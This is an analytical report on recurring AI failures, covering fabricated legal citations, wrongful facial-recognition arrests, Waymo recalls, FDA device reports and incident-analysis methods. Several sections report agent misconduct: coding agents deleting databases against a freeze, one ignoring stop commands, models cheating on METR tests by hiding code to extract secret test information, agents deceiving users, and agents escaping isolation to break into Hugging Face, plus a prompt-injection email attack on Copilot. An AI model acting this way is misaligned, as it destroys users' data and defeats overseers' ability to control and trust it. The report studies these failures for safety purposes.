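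Most of the 1,492 American cases involve people representing themselves, but 587 involve a lawyer. Vaquill counted 4 of the lawyer cases from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. Canadian courts and tribunals also flagged fictitious citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, according to National Magazine (2026). In about a quarter of the Canadian decisions, the court did not find or presume that AI was responsible.

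These numbers don't show that AI tools have become less reliable, because more people now use them to write legal documents and judges have learned to look for fake cases. But each entry in Charlotin's list is based on a decision about a particular filing, which is much better evidence than a press report.

When a user asks for case law, most publicly available AI tools compose something that resembles a citation instead of searching a legal database, National Magazine explains. Retrieving real documents before answering helps, but legal research tools that do this still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

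The same mechanism affects products from several companies. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers. In most of the other entries, nobody established which tool the lawyer had used.

The obvious remedy is to look up every case before filing, and lawyers have had good reason to do so since 2023. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, points out that the problem persists even though courts have issued standing orders about AI and bar associations have published ethics opinions and run courses. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not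 exist, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

National Magazine argues that such measures have failed to slow the problem because they target only users, not the companies that make the tools. This may be right, but the counts don't prove it, since they would also rise if lawyers had become more careful but used AI far more often.

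### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police use facial-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a collection of photographs. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have been linked to the technology. Three that reached the courts in 2026 are very similar.

In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Facial recognition software had matched his photograph to the suspect's image, but he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026.

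In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested a man for check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a facial recognition match as enough grounds for arrest without corroborating it, as McConvey reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

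In cases from three states, the software apparently picked the wrong person and the police relied too heavily on its answer. The mistaken identity is well supported in the Florida and Kentucky cases, but what the officers did to check the match is still in dispute. The Kentucky detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has only refused to dismiss the case. In that November 2026 ruling, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The lawsuits also contain little information about why the software picked these people, which would matter to anyone trying to improve it.

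The Florence police department's policy treated face recognition matches only as leads that could not establish identity by themselves, according to the complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If the complaint is accurate, the department already had the right rule and the detective didn't follow it.

These cases also come to light slowly. The Florida man sued about three years after his arrest, so lawsuits over arrests made in 2025 and 2026 may still be filed.

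### Agents that destroy data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database, then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Replit's chief executive apologised.

Wang and colleagues describe several later cases. Some of the agents were writing software, and others were tidying a desktop or an inbox.

| Date | Agent | What was lost | What went wrong |
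|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit | A company's live database | The agent broke an explicit freeze on changes |
| 2025 | Google Antigravity | An entire drive partition | While clearing one project's cache, it ran a command that bypassed the recycle bin |
| December 2025 | Amazon Kiro | A cloud service in mainland China, for about 13 hours | It inherited an engineer's permissions and deleted the environment it was meant to fix |
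| 2026 | Claude Cowork | A folder with about 15 years of family photographs | The user could not see which files it was removing |
| April 2026 | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 | The live database and backups of a company called PocketOS | An access token meant for managing domains also allowed deletion |
| 2026 | OpenClaw | More than 200 emails | It ignored repeated commands to stop |

These incidents mostly involve similar harms with different mechanisms. A reliable stop button might have saved some of the emails, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, whose data disappeared in about nine seconds. Kiro and the Cursor agent both had permissions that went well beyond the task, so they are better evidence that one mechanism recurs at different companies. The Kiro outage was also at least the second such disruption at Amazon within months.

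The causes are only partly established. Somebody with access to the systems can check what a token allowed or which command an agent ran, but finding out why the agent chose that command is much harder. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. Newspapers gave prominence to the Cursor agent's later statement, "I violated every principle I was given," but it is not reliable evidence of the cause. An investigator would want the logs, the instructions and preferably a repeat of the same conditions.

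The remedies long predate coding agents. Administrators restrict who can delete data, keep backups out of reach of the live system and require a second person to approve risky changes. Some of these protections existed in the cases above but did not work. PocketOS had backups, but the same token could delete them. Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but Kiro inherited the permissions of an engineer who could bypass that rule. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the incident.

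Replit's user relied on a written prohibition instead. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, whereas restricting its permissions can make the action impossible. The OpenClaw case supports their argument. Its user, a director of alignment at Meta, could not stop the agent from her phone and had to end the process on her computer.

### Agents that cheat on their tests

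AI agents also find ways to score well without doing the work. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

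The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, gave about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

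METR had already documented similar behaviour in models from more than one company. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Many happened during tests, so METR uses "incident" more broadly than the rest of these sections, where it means a harmful event.

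The 44 cases are not a random sample:

- Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests. Its staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the most interesting after a quick review.
- Twenty-four come from public documents that an AI agent searched. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, supplied 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
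- Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

Anthropic's large share therefore reflects how much it published more than how its models compare with others. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it concedes that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its authority and deceived somebody. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR sorted the incidents into four severity levels and used Claude Opus 4.7 to score them within each level. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card, which is one reason to treat those scores with caution.

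METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the work or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Nobody has established exactly why agents cheat. A natural explanation is that training rewards a model for passing a test, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to pass. METR considered such incentives in its risk report, but it believes that the prompt and the wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. After a later intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour.

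Known safeguards were partly in use when the cheating recurred, and they helped people detect it but did not prevent it. OpenAI monitored its internal deployments and told METR about incidents it found. R&D World notes that OpenAI also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results in its own report on GPT-5.6. METR finds the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its cheating.

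### Looking for patterns across hundreds of incidents

The four series are easy to recognise because their harms are easy to name. Two larger studies searched a collection of incidents for recurring failures.

Wang and colleagues drew on 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC Repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database, as of June 17, 2026. They searched for 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They rejected 135 because the system wasn't an agent, 52 because it had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the failure did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. That left 695 incidents.

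The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 139 of the 695 incidents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 failure modes, which is good for this kind of work. The two researchers then divided the remaining incidents between them.

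The most common failure mode, found in 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which the agent did more than its user had asked or reached further than the user understood. In 224 incidents, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152 an error went unnoticed until it had affected other people or later actions. One incident could have several failure modes.

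Two people may agree on how to label incidents without having found a mechanism the incidents share. For example, the boundary violations include an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought a dozen eggs after a journalist asked it only to find cheap ones. Both systems went beyond the request, but an engineer would probably fix them in different ways. Some recurrence is almost guaranteed with categories this broad, so it is less impressive that none of the 23 missed incidents needed a new one.

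Wang and colleagues also define agents broadly, including conversational chatbots and voice assistants, and they classed 65 percent of the incidents as low autonomy. All 12 failure modes occurred at both high and low autonomy. They conclude that the form of a failure depends heavily on the system's setup, such as whether a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The deletion cases make this plausible. A stronger test, which they propose but did not run, would give the same model the same task under different settings.

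In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) used narrower categories and better information about causes. They studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that summarises them. The public records of 12 open-source projects provided 97 incidents, and anonymised company reports provided the other 53. Each incident needed a documented root-cause analysis and either a visible effect on users or an alert to the engineer on call. Requiring a root-cause analysis makes the reported causes more reliable but excludes failures that nobody could explain.

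Two researchers labelled the incidents and identified 23 failure modes. They calculated their agreement score, a kappa of 0.84, after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it is less informative than it looks. The most common failure mode, at 10.7 percent of incidents, was a search index that had become outdated or no longer matched the rest of the system. In one case, a scheduled job changed the software that converted documents into numbers but not the software that converted users' questions. For nine days, the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents, until a user's complaint prompted an investigation.

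In about half of the incidents, every automatic health check passed while the answers were wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. They rarely make the news, so the public databases probably miss most of them.

Some failures recurred even though engineers knew the remedy. In one incident, an agent kept retrying a failed request all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. Its software lacked a rule to wait longer after each failure, which Paul and Nandy describe as a common first line of defence. Endless retries and similar deadlocks made up 6 percent of the incidents.

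The study's company reports came from a small number of organisations, and readers can't inspect them. At least one example is also doubtful. Paul and Nandy describe a system that dropped results because a threshold of 0.85 had become 0.85000000000000001, but the standard number format in both programming languages involved stores those two values identically.

### Recurrence without a rate

Two well-documented events are enough to show that a failure has recurred if they are separate and share a mechanism. Undiscovered cases can't overturn this finding, because they could only add to the count. Estimating a rate is much harder, because it depends on how many failures went undiscovered and how much the systems were used. Excessive permissions contributed to both the Kiro outage and the loss of PocketOS's data, whether agents completed a thousand tasks or a billion in the time between the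 two.

Without a failure rate, nobody can say whether agents delete databases more often than human engineers do, or whether newer models are safer. METR can calculate how often models cheat on its own tests because it knows how many attempts it ran, but those tests may not resemble ordinary use. Driverless cars also have repeated failures, but their failure rates are easier to measure because companies can count the miles the cars drive.

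The evidence of recurrence is strongest for invented citations, because courts have examined so many separate filings. It is also strong for cheating, since METR observed the behaviour directly and several developers' models have shown it. The wrongful arrests clearly form a series, although courts have yet to settle how much checking the police did in the three recent cases. The evidence is more mixed for data loss, because the harm has recurred but only some of the cases share a mechanism.

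It is harder to tell how well the remedies work, because the records show when a remedy was missing, ignored or inadequate, but rarely when it worked. A lawyer who looks up every citation and removes the fake ones never appears in Charlotin's database, and an agent that lacks permission to delete a database doesn't make the news.

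## Do driverless cars and medical AI have better records?

Laws required makers of cars and medical devices to report dangerous failures to regulators long before their products used AI. Those laws also cover driverless cars and AI-based medical devices, so some of their failures enter an official record even if no journalist hears about them. That record is much fuller for driverless cars than for AI-based medical devices.

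### What companies must report after a crash

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies working on automated driving to report their crashes. This Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Individual drivers don't have to report crashes under it.

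The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all of the driving, at least under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A *Level 2 driver-assistance system* steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. For both, companies report only crashes on public roads in which the system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed back control just before the impact.

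The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

| What the crash involved | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle that needed towing | Within five days | No report |
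| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

An allegation in a news story or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the crash. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

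The 2025 amendments made the order less demanding. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash or companies with nothing to report to file monthly reports. It also exempted many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the paperwork should now take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

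The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting requirements for another three years. The public comments were mostly supportive, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more information, but it refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. It also refused to require companies to report the miles each fleet drives. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and can ask for a company's mileage if it opens an investigation.

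Without the mileage, researchers usually can't turn the counts into rates. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the details an outsider would most need to work out the cause: the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. In earlier reports, companies sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, according to NHTSA's page of crash data.

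### Do Waymo's cars crash less often than people?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. This has allowed researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports to NHTSA and the human baseline from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human baseline that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries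 were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent), and those with airbag deployments were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98 percent).

A company's study of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers made crash records for human drivers and driverless cars comparable. People fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to tell NHTSA even when a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot. The researchers therefore reviewed the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included every crash that set off an airbag, for example,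 but not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 159 qualified. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including 64 in driverless operation. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

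At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 of these crashes instead of 64. If crashes happen independently, Waymo's count could plausibly have been anywhere from about 49 to 82 by chance, which would be a reduction of 59 to 75 percent. This range doesn't account for errors in judging which crashes people would have reported. But the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept.

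The average also combines very different results from individual cities. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though from a small sample. Both studies depend on Waymo for the mileage and for the first account of each crash, though NHTSA uses police reports, press coverage and complaints to check whether companies report what they should.

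Waymo's more recent figures cover over 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, according to the trade publication EVwire. They show 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 48 at the human rate. Three is a small number to base a percentage on, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be at least about 80 percent.

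These findings can't be extended to other robotaxis. Their operators report crashes but don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

### How many miles would show that deaths are rare?

Comparisons usually focus on injuries and airbags because deaths are too rare for a fleet to measure quickly. Suppose cars have a constant death rate of *r* per mile and drive *n* miles. The probability that nobody dies is

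P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If the cars have had no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that record would have a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

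n = 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. Showing that it was at most half the human rate would take 550 million miles. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show that its crash rate was no higher than theirs with about 750,000 crash-free miles.

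Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in March 2026, so it would have passed 275 million that summer. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths caused by another driver. With one death counted, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

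Two of the assumptions are also doubtful. The national death rate includes deaths on rural highways and other roads unlike the city streets where Waymo has driven most of its miles. The formula also treats every mile as a test of the same system, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A hundred million safe miles with last year's version would not show whether engineers introduced a mistake last week.

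Aviation faced a harder version of this problem in the 1970s. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the Federal Aviation Administration decided that a computerised flight-control system should fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, a direct test would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The regulator accepted analysis instead. Engineers built in redundant computers, introduced faults to see how the systems responded, and used mathematical models to estimate how often every backup would fail at once. The column argues that driverless cars need similar evidence, because counts of miles and fatal accidents don't show which unusual situations the cars have encountered.

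### The towed pickup truck

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an error in predicting how the pickup would move. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make such an odd mistake within minutes of each other, but these cars ran the same software. The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days after they happened, began installing new software on December 20 and had updated every affected car by January 12.

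Waymo did not file the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, until February 16, after several more discussions with the regulator. Because Waymo owns all of its cars, nobody had to bring one to a garage, and the recall mostly put on record a defect the company had already repaired.

This fix may well have worked. In May 2024 NHTSA opened a broader investigation after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars. According to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025), NHTSA closed the case 14 months later without further action, citing two later recalls, neither of which concerned towed vehicles. But Waymo describes encounters like the one in Phoenix as exceptionally rare. The absence of another such collision would be much better evidence that the fix worked if Waymo published how many badly towed vehicles its cars had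 since passed safely.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then drove past it while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software wrongly treated them as blocking the bus.

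Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

None of these events had to appear in the crash reports to NHTSA, because none involved or caused a collision. The evidence came from Waymo's monitoring, from citations and from local school districts, whose buses may carry cameras to catch drivers who fail to stop. Austin's district recorded 19 violations, including a clear near miss in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

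Austin ISD soon doubted the repair, complaining that five of the violations happened after Waymo's November 5 letter saying that updates were in place. This alone doesn't prove that the new software failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old version.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car initially stopped, as it should have, so the November fix may have worked as intended, but it didn't guard against a mistaken human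 answer.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations, in addition to Austin's 19. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

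The recall thus failed to stop the violations, at least in the first months. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, counts two failed fixes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also disputes Waymo's position that its cars were better than people at this task. His back-of-the-envelope estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. A firm comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Total mileage is a poor substitute, because a robotaxi that works in the city all morning will meet more stopped school buses per mile than a commuter on a freeway.

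The bus problem also shows that a system with a good average safety record can still have a serious defect. Waymo's cars could cause far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers and still be worse at one task, especially if mistakes at that task seldom cause collisions.

In two later recalls, Waymo acted before it had a complete software fix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and records that all of them had received an interim remedy. Another 2026 recall covers cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Keeping a car away from a situation it can't handle is a cruder remedy than changing its software to handle it, but it is easier to check.

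### Safety cases and international rules

None of the school-bus failures required a broken part. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that car engineers divide safety problems between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities or are misused in foreseeable ways.

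UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is a broader standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the work on its first draft. The standard requires a developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists hazards and other matters that the argument must address, such as sensor failures, unusual road users, maintenance and software updates. Independent assessors then look for gaps in the argument. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe particular road tests or a maximum crash rate, so a developer has to set its own safety targets and defend them.

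UL 4600, which is voluntary in the United States, uses field data in the form of *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a developer might claim that its cars remain stopped for school buses, and decide in advance how many violations per 10,000 encounters would call that claim into question. If the cars exceed the limit, the developer has to find out why and revise the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. A separate indicator could track how often remote assistants give wrong answers. Developers can therefore learn from near misses, which they can't do from NHTSA's crash reports, provided that they choose sensible indicators and take bad results seriously.

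The United Nations has binding rules for countries that choose to apply them. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general, and its parent body planned to vote on them in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have a safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles on the road.

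The United States does not apply these UN regulations, and NHTSA is at an earlier stage with its own rules. The regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, includes a plan to seek comments on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA eventually wants repeatable tests of specific driving skills, along with measures for predicting and tracking safety.

### What the FDA's reports reveal about medical AI

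The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. On paper, this requirement is broader than NHTSA's because it covers some failures that hurt nobody. Hospitals have separate reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that they can't establish how often a device fails.

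In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues published a study of MAUDE in *npj Digital Medicine*. They found 943 reports for more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of these reports, including a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor.

Those products weren't necessarily unusually dangerous. A patient may use a glucose monitor several times a day and notice at once when a reading makes no sense, while a mistake by software that helps radiologists read scans may go undiscovered for months. The many devices with no reports may be safe, little used or wrong in ways that are hard to notice. MAUDE doesn't record how much each device is used, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

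It is often unclear whether AI contributed to the failure. In a 2024 article in the same journal, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25 percent) and that another 148 (34 percent) contained too little information to tell. Reports about an "AI device" can result from bad predictions, but also from faults such as a broken cable, which provide little information about AI.

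David Lyell and colleagues learned more from the descriptions in an earlier study of 266 events, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82 percent of the events. Only 7 percent involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm a patient as problems with the device itself. Sixteen percent of all the events involved actual harm. These figures cover only reported events, but they suggest that testing the algorithm alone would miss many problems.

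Some failures don't fit the reporting form, which is for describing a particular event and classifying the result as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Babic and colleagues argue that such reports are a poor way to detect an AI device whose performance declines because its patients or equipment differ from those in its training data.

Suppose a hospital uses software to flag possible strokes on brain scans. In the manufacturer's tests, the software missed 10 percent of strokes. After the hospital buys a new scanner, it begins to miss 15 percent. If the hospital sees 200 strokes a year, the software will now miss 30 instead of 20. Each miss looks like one of the expected errors, and a doctor may catch it before the patient comes to harm, so nobody may think to report it. The same would be true if the software became less accurate only for older patients or for one ethnic group. To detect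 the change, the hospital would have to keep comparing the software's answers with the eventual diagnoses, including for scans it read correctly.

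## What does a full investigation of one AI failure reveal?

A hospital that discovers its stroke software has become less accurate still has to find out why. It needs a *root-cause analysis*, an inquiry into the technical and organisational conditions that made a failure possible.

A database entry rarely goes as far as a full investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database listed the cause as "distributional bias", a label that an editor can assign from public information. An investigator with access to the company's records could check whether bad instructions had misled the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. If so, the company could rewrite those instructions.

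### Causes and records

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups, and one incident may well involve all of them.

- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering, and even OpenAI wasn't sure why. It suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination.
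- *Contextual factors* are the conditions of a particular use: the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. A customer-service agent may give vague advice because a limit on requests has cut it off from the customer's order history.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. A coding assistant might overlook a function that already exists and write a duplicate. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that it has a humanlike mind.

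To find out which causes contributed to a failure, an investigator needs records that may contain private or commercially sensitive information. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in every incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Type of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs, written reasoning and actions, with times |
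| System documentation and access | The exact version and settings, with links to public documents | Training details and a log of changes; in serious cases, access to the same version of the model |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned and any errors |

Some of these records are kept only briefly or not at all. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to store nothing. The agent's written reasoning is often especially revealing, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

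Public advisories describe the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but without such records, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot treated the email's hidden commands as its user's request or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft would probably need different fixes for those two errors.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers and relied on isolating the models instead. Agents running on the two models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

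Two detailed reports followed in August. OpenAI wrote one, and two METR staff members wrote the other with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analysed what the agents had done and why.

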